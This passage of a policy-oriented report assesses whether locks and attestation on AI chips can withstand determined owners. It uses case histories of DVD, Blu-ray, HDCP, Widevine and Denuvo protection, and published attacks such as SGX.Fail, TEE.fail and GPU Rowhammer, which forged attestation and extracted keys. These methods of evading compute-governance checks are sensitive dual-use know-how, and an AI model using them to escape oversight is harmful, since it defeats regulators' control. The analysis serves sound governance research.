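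Other differences favour the maker of AI chips. An AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, which discourages casual experiments, and far fewer people own one than own a console. But those owners have much more to gain from breaking the protection than gamers do, and they can pay people to look for flaws with no guarantee of finding any, work that volunteers usually did on consoles.

O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a working life of about three years, which gives a rough standard for comparing the consoles. Attackers seriously broke the protections on the original Xbox, the Xbox 360 and the first Switch well within that time. The PlayStation 3's protections lasted longer, though for most of that period Sony allowed users to run Linux. The Xbox One's lasted four times the three-year standard. The PlayStation 5's start-up code also held for more than three years, but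 attackers could get in through the console's other software without touching that code.

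## Copy protection for films and PC games: case histories and sales data

A console maker designs every machine that plays its games, but film studios have had to trust players from many manufacturers, including programs on ordinary PCs. Each player has to be able to decrypt the film, so someone who extracts the keys from the weakest one can copy the film for everyone, including people who own no player. Publishers of PC games have a similar problem, and their sales provide the best measurement of how much copy protection is worth before someone breaks it.

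### DVDs: a weak cipher and a badly hidden key

The film industry introduced the Content Scramble System (CSS) for DVDs around 1996. Each player manufacturer received a secret player key. Every disc carried about 400 encrypted copies of a disc key, one for each player key, so any licensed player could decrypt one of them. The player then used the disc key to recover the keys to the film. CSS relied on manufacturers to hide their player keys, and its designers also kept the cipher secret.

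In 1999 hackers found a player key in a Windows program from Xing Technology, which had not hidden the key properly. They used it to write DeCSS, a small program that saved a decrypted film to a hard disk. Jon Lech Johansen, the Norwegian teenager who released it, said he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player.

Leaving Xing's key off new discs would not have stopped copying for long, because within weeks of DeCSS, Frank Stevenson showed how to calculate a disc key without any player key. CSS keys were only 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a flaw in the cipher cut the search to about 34 million. A home computer could finish it in under a minute. The industry could not change the cipher without leaving every existing player unable to play new discs.

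### Blu-ray: keys that the industry could revoke

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) succeeded CSS and protected Blu-ray and its short-lived rival, HD DVD. It used a public, well-tested cipher with 128-bit keys, and hackers defeated AACS without breaking the cipher. The system's designers expected keys to leak from some players, so they included a way to revoke those keys.

Each player holds a set of device keys, and each disc carries a table called the Media Key Block. To play a film, the player goes through three steps:

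1. It uses a device key to calculate a processing key.
2. It uses the processing key to decrypt an entry in the table, which gives it the media key for that disc.
3. It combines the media key with an identifier on the disc to unlock the title key, which decrypts the film.

The AACS consortium revokes a player by changing the table on new discs so that the player can no longer calculate the media key from its device keys. Other players can still calculate it.

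The weak point was again software on PCs. A program that plays a film must keep the keys in the computer's memory, where the owner can look for them. In December 2006 a hacker called muslix64 released BackupHDDVD, a program that decrypted a disc if the user supplied the title key. Other people searched the memory of running player software for title keys, and by mid-January 2007 a website was collecting them.

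A title key decrypts only one film, but in February hackers found a processing key that could decrypt every AACS disc released up to then. The AACS consortium sent legal demands to websites that published the key, a 16-byte number. Administrators of the news site Digg first removed it, then gave in to their users and let it stay.

On 16 April 2007 the consortium announced that it had revoked the keys of the two main software players. Users had to install an update, which also hid the new keys better, before they could play new films. The first discs with a changed table reached shops in May, 14 weeks after the processing key became public, but hackers had already broken their copy protection.

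| Version of the key table | First discs | First known circumvention | Time the version held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | About 10 months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | None |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | Less than a day |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | About 6½ months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | About 6 months |

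The last two rows probably overstate how long the protection lasted. They use the date when hobbyists published keys or a decrypted disc, but a commercial program, AnyDVD HD, may have been able to copy those discs sooner, since its maker said the program did not depend on leaked keys.

Revocation stopped the compromised players from opening new discs, as designed, but it could not protect discs already sold, because nobody can change the table on a pressed disc. It also gave the industry little time, because the updated players still had to keep their new keys in a PC's memory. For 4K Blu-ray, the industry therefore required PCs to handle the keys inside a protected area of Intel's processors, but researchers later broke that protection too.

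### HDCP: separate keys from a single table

Intel developed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television. Each device has its own secrets, but the licensing body calculated them all from a single master table of 40 by 40 numbers.

Each device has a public code of 40 bits, 20 of which are ones. If *S* is the master table and *u* is a device's code, the device's secrets are the 40 numbers *Su*. Two devices, A and B, exchange their public codes, and each adds up those of its own secrets that the other's code marks with a one. Because the table is symmetric, both arrive at the same number, which they use as a shared key:

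K = u_B · (S u_A) = u_A · (S u_B)

For example, suppose a two-by-two table has 3 and 5 in its top row and 5 and 2 in its bottom row. A player with the code 10 receives the first column, 3 and 5, as its secrets. A television with the code 01 receives the second column, 5 and 2. The player picks its second number and the television picks its first, so both get 5. But anyone who reads the secrets out of both devices has the whole table.

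With the real table, an attacker needs the secrets of about 40 devices. Scott Crosby and four colleagues described this attack in 2001. In September 2010 someone anonymously published the master table, which took up about 11 kilobytes, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine. Nobody has established how it leaked, though an attacker could have calculated it from devices on sale in shops.

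HDCP also had a revocation list, which new discs could carry to players. The list could block a device whose secrets had leaked, but it was useless once the master table was public. Anyone could then calculate valid secrets for any code, including that of a popular television, and blocking that code would have blocked legitimate owners too. The only fix was a new version of HDCP based on independent keys, which worked only on new equipment.

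The leak made little difference to film piracy, because people could already copy the discs directly. Intel pointed out that using the table in practice would require building a chip. In 2011, researchers at the Ruhr University in Bochum built a working interceptor from about €200 worth of parts.

### Widevine: software and hardware levels

Widevine, which Google bought in 2010, protects streams from Netflix and many other services. Each device or copy of the software holds a secret key, which it uses to prove to the service that it may receive the keys to a film. At Level 1, the device handles both the film's keys and the decrypted video inside a protected part of its processor. Level 2 protects only the keys this way, and at Level 3 ordinary software handles both. Streaming services usually send their best picture quality only to Level 1 devices.

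Google's Widevine Level 3 hides its key by scattering it through the program's calculations. In January 2019 the researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken it in a few evenings. He used a known technique, causing small errors in the encryption and comparing the faulty results with correct ones to work out the key. Google can replace Level 3 through a software update, and streaming services had already limited their losses by sending it lower-quality video.

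Level 1 is much harder to break, but it has also failed on some devices. In 2021 the researcher Qi Zhao showed how flaws in the protected area of phones with Qualcomm chips exposed their Level 1 keys. A service can then immediately refuse the affected device or treat it as Level 3, because every stream requires a new request to its servers, whereas AACS had to wait for new discs. 4K copies of streamed films still circulate. A piracy group loses a device and some work when a service revokes the device, but it needs only one working device for each film.

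### The darknet argument

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers explained why any protection for films and music would leak. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copies, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. They started from three assumptions:

1. Some users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
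2. People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those people.

If all three hold, a protection system can only delay the first copy. After that, its strength no longer matters for that film, because everyone else downloads the copy and never encounters the protection.

Biddle and colleagues also called a system weak against "break-once, break everywhere" if someone who breaks one player learns something that opens every other player of the same type. Their term is an older name for "break once, run everywhere", and their example was CSS. A system is strong if breaking one player does not help with the next.

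Even a strong system is not enough to protect a film, because a thief has to break only one player. If every player in the world had independent keys and a thief needed a month in a laboratory to open one, the other players would stay protected, but the thief would still have a film that anyone could copy.

Biddle and colleagues acknowledged that their argument depends on how well the sharing network works. If people can share only within small isolated groups, even a weak lock is highly effective, because most groups have nobody who can break it. Lawsuits had already shut down Napster, an early music-sharing service, by targeting its central index. Biddle and colleagues also expected less copying of goods sold to corporations, since most companies try to obey the law and police their own networks.

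This account of timing fits the evidence from consoles and mining cards. Existing locks had typically lasted for months or years, but few people wanted what they protected, and unprotected copies were often available. CSS, the lock on DVDs, failed soon after film sharing became practical through compression, larger disks and faster connections. Low demand was therefore probably part of the reason CSS lasted three years.

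The paper's discussion of invisible marks in films bears directly on workload detection. Some companies wanted players to look for such a mark and refuse to play unauthorised copies. Biddle and colleagues predicted that people would learn to remove the marks. Owners could replace a detector in software, while a detector in hardware could become useless "within days of deployment" and then stay in use for years. A player with a detector would be less useful than a competitor's without one, so manufacturers were unlikely to include detectors unless the law required them.

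Nvidia's mining limiter did better than this prediction, since its second version held for almost three months before miners partly bypassed it. The limiter detected mining from memory reads that mining requires, so miners couldn't simply remove them as they could a watermark. But Nvidia still had the renewal problem that the paper describes.

A business can survive leaks in its copy protection. Biddle and colleagues noted that DVDs had sold far better than the industry expected, although CSS had failed in 1999. They advised sellers to compete with pirates on convenience and price, and warned that stricter protection makes the legal copy less attractive. A studio can tolerate leaks as long as most people still pay. A government that wants to keep computing power from a particular rival can't rely on most customers complying, because the rival may be the only customer that matters.

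### Volckmann's estimate of the value of delay

Few studies have measured how much revenue copy protection brings in before it is cracked. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, did so for Denuvo, the best-known protection for PC games. He analysed 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise's *Games*.

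Denuvo ties a game to the buyer's computer. The first time the game starts, it sends a description of the computer to a server, which returns a permission valid only on that computer. Checks hidden throughout the game then compare the permission with the computer. To make a traditional crack, someone has to find and disable those checks, and has to start again with each new game.

A simple comparison of cracked and uncracked games could be misleading. If crackers targeted the most popular games first, for example, cracked games might sell better even if piracy reduced their sales. Volckmann therefore looked for traits that predicted a fast crack. TechSpot reported that he found none in popularity, price, genre or gameplay. This let him treat the date of a crack as close to random, as TweakTown explained, and attribute later differences in revenue to piracy. Steam does not publish sales, so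 he used the number of user reviews and players as substitutes, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

The estimated loss depended heavily on when the crack appeared. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives these figures:

| When the crack appeared | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| In the week of release | About 20% |
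| After 6 weeks | About 5% |
| After 12 weeks | Close to zero |

For a game that would have earned $50 million without piracy, a crack in the first week would cost $10 million, and a crack after six weeks would cost $2.5 million. Six weeks of protection would therefore save $7.5 million, and another six weeks would save most of the remaining $2.5 million. Copy protection can pay for itself even if someone is certain to break it, because people buy most copies of a game soon after its release.

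Press reports agree that the effect is substantial but give different averages. TechSpot says Denuvo protected about 15% of revenue across the sample, heise gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20%, and Slashdot puts the average loss from a crack at 19%. The figures may differ because they cover different groups of games.

Reviews and player counts are imperfect measures of revenue because they do not show what each buyer paid. The date of a crack looked random only among games that piracy groups wanted to crack. If those groups ignored games that few people wanted, the uncracked games would be a poor comparison group, and the true loss from piracy might be larger than the estimate.

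Volckmann found little reason to keep Denuvo in a game for more than three months, especially since many players dislike it and it can cause technical problems. Publishers seem to have reached a similar conclusion from experience. According to TechSpot, Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix are among those that have removed Denuvo from games months after release.

An AI chip loses its value much more slowly than a new game loses sales. Denuvo prevented about three-quarters of the loss from piracy in six weeks. If a chip's value to its owner declines steadily to zero over the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume, a lock would have to hold for 18 months, around 13 times as long, to deny the owner three-quarters of that value. Delaying access to a chip is still useful, particularly if a rival needs the computing power soon.

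### Denuvo's record in 2026

Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes Denuvo's reputation, held for years, as nearly impossible to crack. Publishers paid for it because it seriously delayed piracy in the first weeks of sales, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026). That delay largely disappeared in early 2026.

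According to HotHardware, the new method used a hypervisor, which runs beneath Windows, to feed Denuvo false but convincing information about the computer. A pirate no longer had to find every check in a game, because the checks could run normally and still return the wrong result.

Biddle and colleagues had identified this weakness 24 years earlier, writing that a program tied to one computer is safe only if nobody can fake the computer's identity or easily remove the checks. Hypervisor bypasses faked the identity, and traditional cracks remove the checks.

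Pirates bypassed the copy protection on major releases such as *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* within hours, TechSpot reported. DSOGaming found that bypasses had begun to appear before a game's release. Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, promised a countermeasure at the end of March. But on 29 April, *Denuvo cracked* (Fontana, 2026) reported that pirates had got past the protection on practically all single-player games that use Denuvo. The report drew on FitGirl, a well-known distributor of pirated games who is well placed to know but has an interest in seeing Denuvo fail.

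The bypasses were less convenient than ordinary cracks because each user had to weaken Windows' security settings and install an unsigned driver at the lowest level of the system, usually with the help of a guide from a piracy forum. This probably deterred some people who would have downloaded an ordinary cracked game. Volckmann's estimate for a first-week crack therefore probably overstates the loss from a hypervisor bypass alone, though no comparable study covers 2026.

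The anonymous cracker voices38 met the demand for something easier by continuing to disable Denuvo's checks directly. In early September, after a 21-day pause, voices38 released five cracks at once. Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, judged the cracker's tools to have become highly effective. But many of the games were years old, and according to Volckmann's figures, a crack that late costs a publisher almost nothing.

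Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that Denuvo responded that month by suing voices38 in California for circumventing its protection on 26 games. Denuvo does not own the games, so it relied on a US law against breaking digital locks. It did not know who the defendant was, but listed a Reddit account, a Discord account and seven Steam profiles. The Steam profiles could help identify voices38, because crackers usually have to buy a game before they can crack it and Steam keeps payment details. Wilson reported in *Denuvo seeks to unmask ‘voices38’ in ongoing DRM‑cracking lawsuit* that Denuvo began trying to identify voices38 a few weeks later.

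Although the lawsuit did not name DenuvOwO, the group behind the hypervisor bypasses, it had reportedly shut down by 28 September after a member raised the risk of legal action, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). Tagliaferri (2026), in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, noted that other people were still cracking Denuvo games. The closure may slow bypasses for new games, which would help publishers most in the weeks when a game sells best, but it does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

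### Films, locked chips and leaked models

The darknet argument applies only partly to AI chips. A pirate who breaks the lock on a film gets the film itself, but breaking the lock on a chip yields only that one unlocked chip and perhaps a method for unlocking others. How much work the next person must do to unlock another chip varies widely.

| What someone has broken or leaked | What others can obtain | Work for each further user or device |
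|---|---|---|
| Film lock | The film | A download |
| Denuvo, by a traditional crack | The game | A download |
| Denuvo, by a hypervisor bypass | The game and a tool | A download and changes to the PC's security settings |
| Chip lock, by software | A tool | Running the tool on each chip |
| Chip lock, by a physical attack | Instructions | Hours of bench work on each chip |
| AI model's weights | The model | A download, plus enough chips to run it |

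A separate key for each device is therefore much more valuable on chips than on film players. If each chip takes a month in a laboratory to unlock, almost all of them stay locked, but a film studio whose players were equally hard to unlock would still lose the film, because pirates need to unlock only one. The number of chips also limits the damage, since even a perfect unlocking tool can't produce more chips the way pirates can produce more copies of a film.

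A packaged tool can remove most of this advantage, as happened with the mining limiter and the CMP 170HX. This would be even easier in a data centre than among hobbyists, since one administrator can run the same program on thousands of identical machines. An AI chip maker therefore has to prevent one break from working on every chip. HDCP shows that giving each device different secrets is not enough if someone can calculate all of them from a few.

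Revocation would also work differently on a chip. Owners of Blu-ray software accepted updates because they wanted to watch new films. A streaming service can refuse a compromised device at its next request, and even an altered Widevine device needs the service to send the film. The owner of an AI chip has no comparable reason to contact the maker unless the chip needs a renewed operating licence and its licence check still works, because an unlocked chip can already do everything the owner wants.

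Biddle and colleagues thought that tying a program to one computer was easier than protecting a film, because film protection has to keep secrets hidden as well as resist tampering. A performance cap on a chip is closer to the easier problem, since it only has to stop the owner from changing a setting, and the chip can check the maker's signature with a public key, which doesn't need to be hidden. But Biddle and colleagues also said that people had broken every copy protection system for software up to then.

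Leaked model weights are like the film. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, stored in files that anyone can copy. The darknet argument concerns works that thousands or millions of people receive, so it does not apply while a company keeps the weights on its own servers. Once someone publishes the files, the company cannot revoke them, and each new user can have a complete copy without repeating the theft. But users still need computing power to run the model, so a lock on chips could limit how widely people use a large leaked model, even though it could not stop them from copying it.

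## Laboratory attacks on chips that vouch for their own software

When a chip checks a licence or a firmware update, the private key stays with the maker. In remote attestation, the chip signs a report about itself, so the private key has to be inside the hardware, where the owner can try to extract it. Film studios had the same problem with the keys hidden in disc players.

### What the signing key protects

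Several of the AI restrictions that Ansari reviews rely on such reports. To enforce a location rule, servers at known places time a chip's answers to their challenges. This works only if the answers provably come from that chip. A regulator checking compliance with a limit on training needs proof of which software the chip ran, and an issuer might demand the same proof before renewing an operating licence. A fixed performance cap needs no report, so stealing the key would not remove it.

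Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 analysis by IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed how Nvidia's H100 produces a report. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it combines a fused secret with fingerprints of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs the reports. Each report has 64 records, including fingerprints of firmware and settings. The outside party then takes three steps:

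1. It checks that a chain of certificates connects the signing key to Nvidia.
2. It asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate in the chain has lost its validity.
3. It compares the fingerprints with a list of values that Nvidia has approved.

Altered firmware has a different fingerprint, so a genuine report would reveal it. But anyone who holds the signing key can write the approved fingerprints into a report, whatever the chip is running. A stolen key could also defeat a location check, since a computer in a permitted country could answer the challenges while the chip ran somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the concern that a party to an agreement could build in a back door for extracting the keys.

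### SGX.Fail and the 4K Blu-ray player

Most of the experiments were attacks on the processors of PCs and servers, which offered attestation before AI chips did. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) run part of a program in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that even the operating system cannot read.

In 2022, researchers tested how well Intel's SGX protected two real products and described the results in *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*. One was PowerDVD, a program that plays 4K Blu-ray discs on PCs. It received its disc keys from a server, which was supposed to send them only to the genuine program running inside SGX. The researchers extracted the attestation keys from a PC whose Intel processor had a known, unpatched flaw. They then ran PowerDVD's protected code outside SGX and used the attestation keys to sign false reports that it was running inside. The server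 could not tell the difference and sent the disc keys.

The attack needed only a PC that the researchers controlled, not laboratory equipment. Intel had been patching SGX flaws, but a patch protects the disc keys only if the server refuses unpatched machines. CyberLink, which makes PowerDVD, accepted unpatched machines because its customers would otherwise have had to install an awkward update to their PCs' start-up software. The researchers found that PC makers took almost two months to release such updates for major flaws.

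The other product was Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions private. Every member's computer held the same master key inside SGX, so the researchers could extract it using one inexpensive PC with a newer flaw. With that key, anyone could have decrypted every private transaction since the current chain began. The flaw became public on 9 August 2022. Intel had planned to keep accepting unpatched machines until March 2023, to give computer makers time to update them, but later moved the date to November 2022.

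A regulator of AI chips would face the same choice. Data centres can install updates more easily than film viewers, but refusing every machine that was late to update would still stop work for customers who had done nothing wrong.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

Intel and AMD later extended this kind of protection, now called confidential computing, to whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. Protecting that much memory meant weakening the encryption. Intel's earlier design for PCs encrypted data differently on each write, but the server design always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that this change helped raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. An eavesdropper still cannot read the data, but can notice when a value reappears at the same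 address, which is sometimes enough to work out a secret.

Three attacks published in 2025 exploited this weakness with a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM misled the processor about where its data was stored. KU Leuven, one of the universities behind the attack, says the board cost less than €50 and that an attacker needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard. According to *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025), WireTap monitored memory traffic and extracted cryptographic keys from SGX. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the boards for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000.

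Both attacks worked on an older type of memory, DDR4. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, which the latest servers use. Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on second-hand equipment and assembled it with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, at least 170 times as much.

TEE.fail matters most for attestation because the researchers extracted a signing key from an Intel server with all its security updates installed, which let them forge reports that appeared to come from a fully trusted machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes. The researchers also needed control of the core of the operating system. An outsider would struggle to get that kind of access in a guarded data centre, but the server's owner already has it.

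The attack worked against Nvidia's AI chips without breaking into the GPU itself. An H100 in confidential mode has to work with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, and software there checks the GPU's report. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and passed off a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own. Two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, then passed Nvidia's check while running with no protection.

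Intel replied in a security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope, and AMD took the same view. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no update can fix the memory encryption in its current processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust new hardware.

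### A root secret that updates cannot replace

On an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan, an attacker does not need to open the case. AMD gives each Milan chip a root secret and applies a one-way function to it repeatedly, producing a chain of values. Each firmware version receives a different value from the chain and derives its signing key from it. New firmware can calculate older versions' keys by applying the function again, but old firmware cannot reverse the function to calculate newer keys. A flaw in old firmware should therefore never let anyone forge a report from new firmware.

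That protection fails if someone obtains the root secret, because the keys for all versions are derived from it. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) obtained it using software alone. They used a flaw that AMD had briefly disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security coprocessor. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the secret but not from writing to them, a mistake similar to the fuse flaw in Nvidia's CMP 170HX.

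AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. That answer is unconvincing when the attacker owns the server, because the old flaw is in start-up code that AMD cannot change, and the owner can reinstall vulnerable firmware at any time. But Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with this key system, and later processors may be safe from it.

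| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX.Fail on PowerDVD, 2022 | An ordinary PC | Control of the PC | Attestation keys, then disc keys | Intel issued patches, but CyberLink did not require them |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under €50 | A memory slot | Data from protected memory | Physical attack is out of scope |
| WireTap, 2025 | Up to about $1,000 | A memory slot | Cryptographic keys from SGX | Physical attack is out of scope |
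| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | A memory slot and the operating system | Signing key from a fully updated Intel server | Physical attack is out of scope |
| Shen and Qin's attack, 2026 | None beyond the server | Control of the server's software and firmware | Root secret behind all of a chip's signing keys | No action necessary |

### When the owner is the attacker

Intel's reply is reasonable for the product it sells. Confidential computing protects a customer's data on a rented server from the cloud company's staff and from hackers who have entered its systems. The customer still relies on the company to guard the building, and the company has good reason to do so because it could lose the customer after a theft.

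An AI restriction reverses this arrangement, because it has to stop the chip's owner, who also guards the building. The owner controls the administrator accounts and the power supply, can study a chip for months, and can buy spare chips to practise on. No victim on the premises would notice the attack and complain. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, Nvidia designed the H100's security features for cloud customers who share hardware, and those features do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

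Some blockchain projects have tried to use this technology to constrain the owners of the machines they run on. Chuang and colleagues note that many of these projects let anyone join from anywhere if their computer passes attestation. BuilderNet, for example, handles millions of dollars a month in Ethereum transactions and relied on Intel's protection to keep its operators honest. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. A restriction on AI chips would rely on hardware in much the same way, but some of the chips' owners would have far more money and engineers than these operators.

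Confidential computing also doesn't guarantee that a machine will keep working, because whoever runs the server can always turn it off. An owner could stop sending reports instead of forging them, and a regulator, unlike a cloud customer, can't respond by moving to another provider. A restriction therefore has to treat missing reports as a violation, or make the chip slow down when it loses contact.

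An owner might also run the approved firmware during a check and replace it afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests defenses such as checks at random times, a hardware counter that reveals firmware changes, and electricity meters outside the chip.

### What researchers reached on Nvidia's H100

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) published the first in-depth examination of the H100's confidential mode, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The same group extended the work in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They recorded the traffic between the driver and the GPU and decoded 1,588 types of command. The commands' contents stayed encrypted, but much of the information about them was unencrypted. Someone who controlled the host computer could follow the commands' progress and possibly repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The duration of large transfers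 also revealed something about their size.

The group also tried to read the chip's control registers, which hold its settings. With the confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations returned values, and Nvidia has not published what they mean. The researchers could not examine Nvidia's closed software for running programs, and they tested only one GPU at a time because their system did not support the mode on several at once.

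These leaks could matter to a hospital or a bank that rents a GPU, but they would hardly help an owner remove a restriction. The group did not report extracting the H100's signing key or running altered firmware on the chip.

Nvidia's assumptions about physical attack leave a larger gap. The H100 does not encrypt its memory while it runs, because the memory sits inside the chip's package. Gu and colleagues describe opening the package and probing the connections as highly impractical, and in their later paper they warn of a high risk of destroying the chip. A thief in someone else's data centre would be unlikely to try this, but an owner with thousands of chips could afford to ruin dozens if one success revealed a flaw it could exploit in all the others.

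Even if an attestation system were sound, its reports could confirm that a chip runs genuine firmware without showing a regulator whether the chip spent the past month training a forbidden model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the H100 has no sealed record of how much it has been used. Software with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or hide the chip's counters.

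Monfared and colleagues therefore tested a method that needs no secret stored in the chip. An outside party sends the GPU timed calculations, and a late answer suggests that the GPU was busy with something else. The tests use extra electricity, and Monfared and colleagues offer them as signs of activity rather than proof. But the attacks on attestation would not defeat these tests, because there is no key to steal.

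### Memory errors on Nvidia GPUs

Another group of attacks uses Rowhammer, a physical weakness in memory chips. A program that reads some memory cells very often can disturb neighbouring cells and change data it has no permission to access. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to show this on Nvidia GPUs with GDDR6 memory, the type found on many graphics cards. The changes cut the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%.

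*GPUBreach* (2026) went further by changing the tables that determine which memory each program may use. The attackers could then read and write other programs' data on the GPU, steal cryptographic keys and gain higher privileges on the host computer. But the paper's reviewers noted that it demonstrated the full attack on only one GPU and used simulated errors in tests on others.

According to *GPUThor* (2026), two further attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also gained higher privileges, but only when a protection for the host's memory was turned off. All four attacks caused only tens of errors in each bank of memory, far fewer than similar attacks on ordinary computers. *GPUThor* varies the pattern of reads to cause more errors, and targets GPUs whose memory corrects small errors automatically.

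These attacks are a concern for cloud companies that let strangers share a GPU, but they are much less useful to a GPU's owner, who already has full privileges on the host computer. The published attacks have damaged models, stolen data and widened the attacker's access, but they have not forged attestation reports or altered firmware. An owner might one day use memory errors to interfere with the software that enforces a restriction, but that would be a different and probably harder attack. The H100 also uses a different type of memory from GDDR6 cards, so results from those cards may not carry over.

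### From one bench to thousands of chips

None of these experiments shows that an owner could bypass the restrictions on a large stock of AI chips without being detected. The researchers needed to succeed on only a few machines, and nobody was trying to catch them.

The number of chips one stolen key could cover depends on what the outside party checks. If it checks only that a report comes from some genuine chip, one key could sign reports for an entire data centre. The relayed GPU report in TEE.fail worked in a similar way. If the outside party keeps a register and expects each chip to report under its own identity, the owner of 10,000 chips needs 10,000 keys.

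Where the key is stored therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a restriction relied on reports from the servers' main processors, and that opening a server and extracting its keys took an hour. With eight GPUs to a server, as in the machine that Gu and colleagues tested, 10,000 AI chips would fill 1,250 servers. Five technicians could finish in a little over six weeks. That would be a small expense for a firm with that many chips, but all five would have to keep the work secret.

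If the restriction instead trusted only keys inside the GPUs, and no software flaw exposed those keys, the owner might have to open 10,000 chip packages and would destroy some of the chips. Ansari considers work on that scale implausible even for states. The cheap attacks of 2025 are therefore a serious warning about AI restrictions that rely on the server's processor, but weaker evidence about those that rely on the GPU alone.

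A firmware flaw found by opening one chip could be used to unlock all the others. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a firmware lock may have a single point of failure, and proposes putting thousands of separate locks on each chip instead.

### Revoking keys and inspecting chips

A chipmaker can revoke a key it knows was stolen, and the H100's attestation procedure already checks for revocation. But the theft is hard to detect because a copied key produces valid reports. The first sign might be one chip's identity appearing in two places at once, which a careful owner could avoid by using each stolen key only for the chip it came from.

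Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all server processors on sale with this kind of protection, so a maker that revoked every key that might be at risk would also cut off its honest customers. Secret Network found a compromise. Within days of a warning from SGX.Fail's researchers, it stopped accepting new members, and about a month later it began readmitting types of processor that did not have the flaw. Its developers estimated that 4% of the computers already in the network had been vulnerable. These steps could not make past transactions secret again if someone had already taken the key.

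Since TEE.fail, several blockchain projects have started to check where a machine is, or to accept only processors on an approved list. Sakurai proposes that organisations sign certificates for their own processors, and they could revoke a certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. The certificates would stop an attacker from passing off a machine at home as one in a bank's data centre, and checking one took about five milliseconds in tests. But the scheme assumes that the organisation guards its machines and signs honestly, so it would not help if the organisation itself wanted to escape a restriction. A treaty body could keep the list of approved processors instead, but it would need its own way to watch the data centres.

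Inspection works best against attacks that alter the chip. Ansari compares it to nuclear safeguards, where tampering has to leave evidence inspectors can find later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses taking apart and scanning a random sample of chips. If an owner had altered 100 chips out of 10,000, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, while a sample of 50 would do so only about 40%. Large samples would be expensive because inspectors would destroy every chip they sampled, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

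Shen and Qin's method permanently changes fuses in the processor, which inspectors could look for. Stealing a key with a board in the memory slot may leave much less evidence, because the attacker could copy the key, remove the board and leave the processor unchanged. Seals on the server cases and cameras in the building would probably give inspectors a better chance of detecting the theft than examining the chips.

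## What states and firms have done under chip export controls

The laboratory attacks show what an owner could do to a few machines, while chip export controls show what a government and its largest companies did when another government tried to deny them computing power. In 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Chinese firms had money, skilled engineers and often their government's backing. If such owners usually respond to a restriction by breaking it, there should be some evidence of that from the four years since the controls began.

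### Chips cut down to fit the rules

The 2022 rules applied to chips that passed both a threshold for computing speed and a threshold for the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia got below the second by slowing NVLink, the connection between its chips. The A800 was an A100 with NVLink reduced from 600 GB per second to 400, and the H800 was an H100 with NVLink reduced from 900 to 400. The H800 also lost most of its speed on 64-bit numbers, which AI hardly uses.

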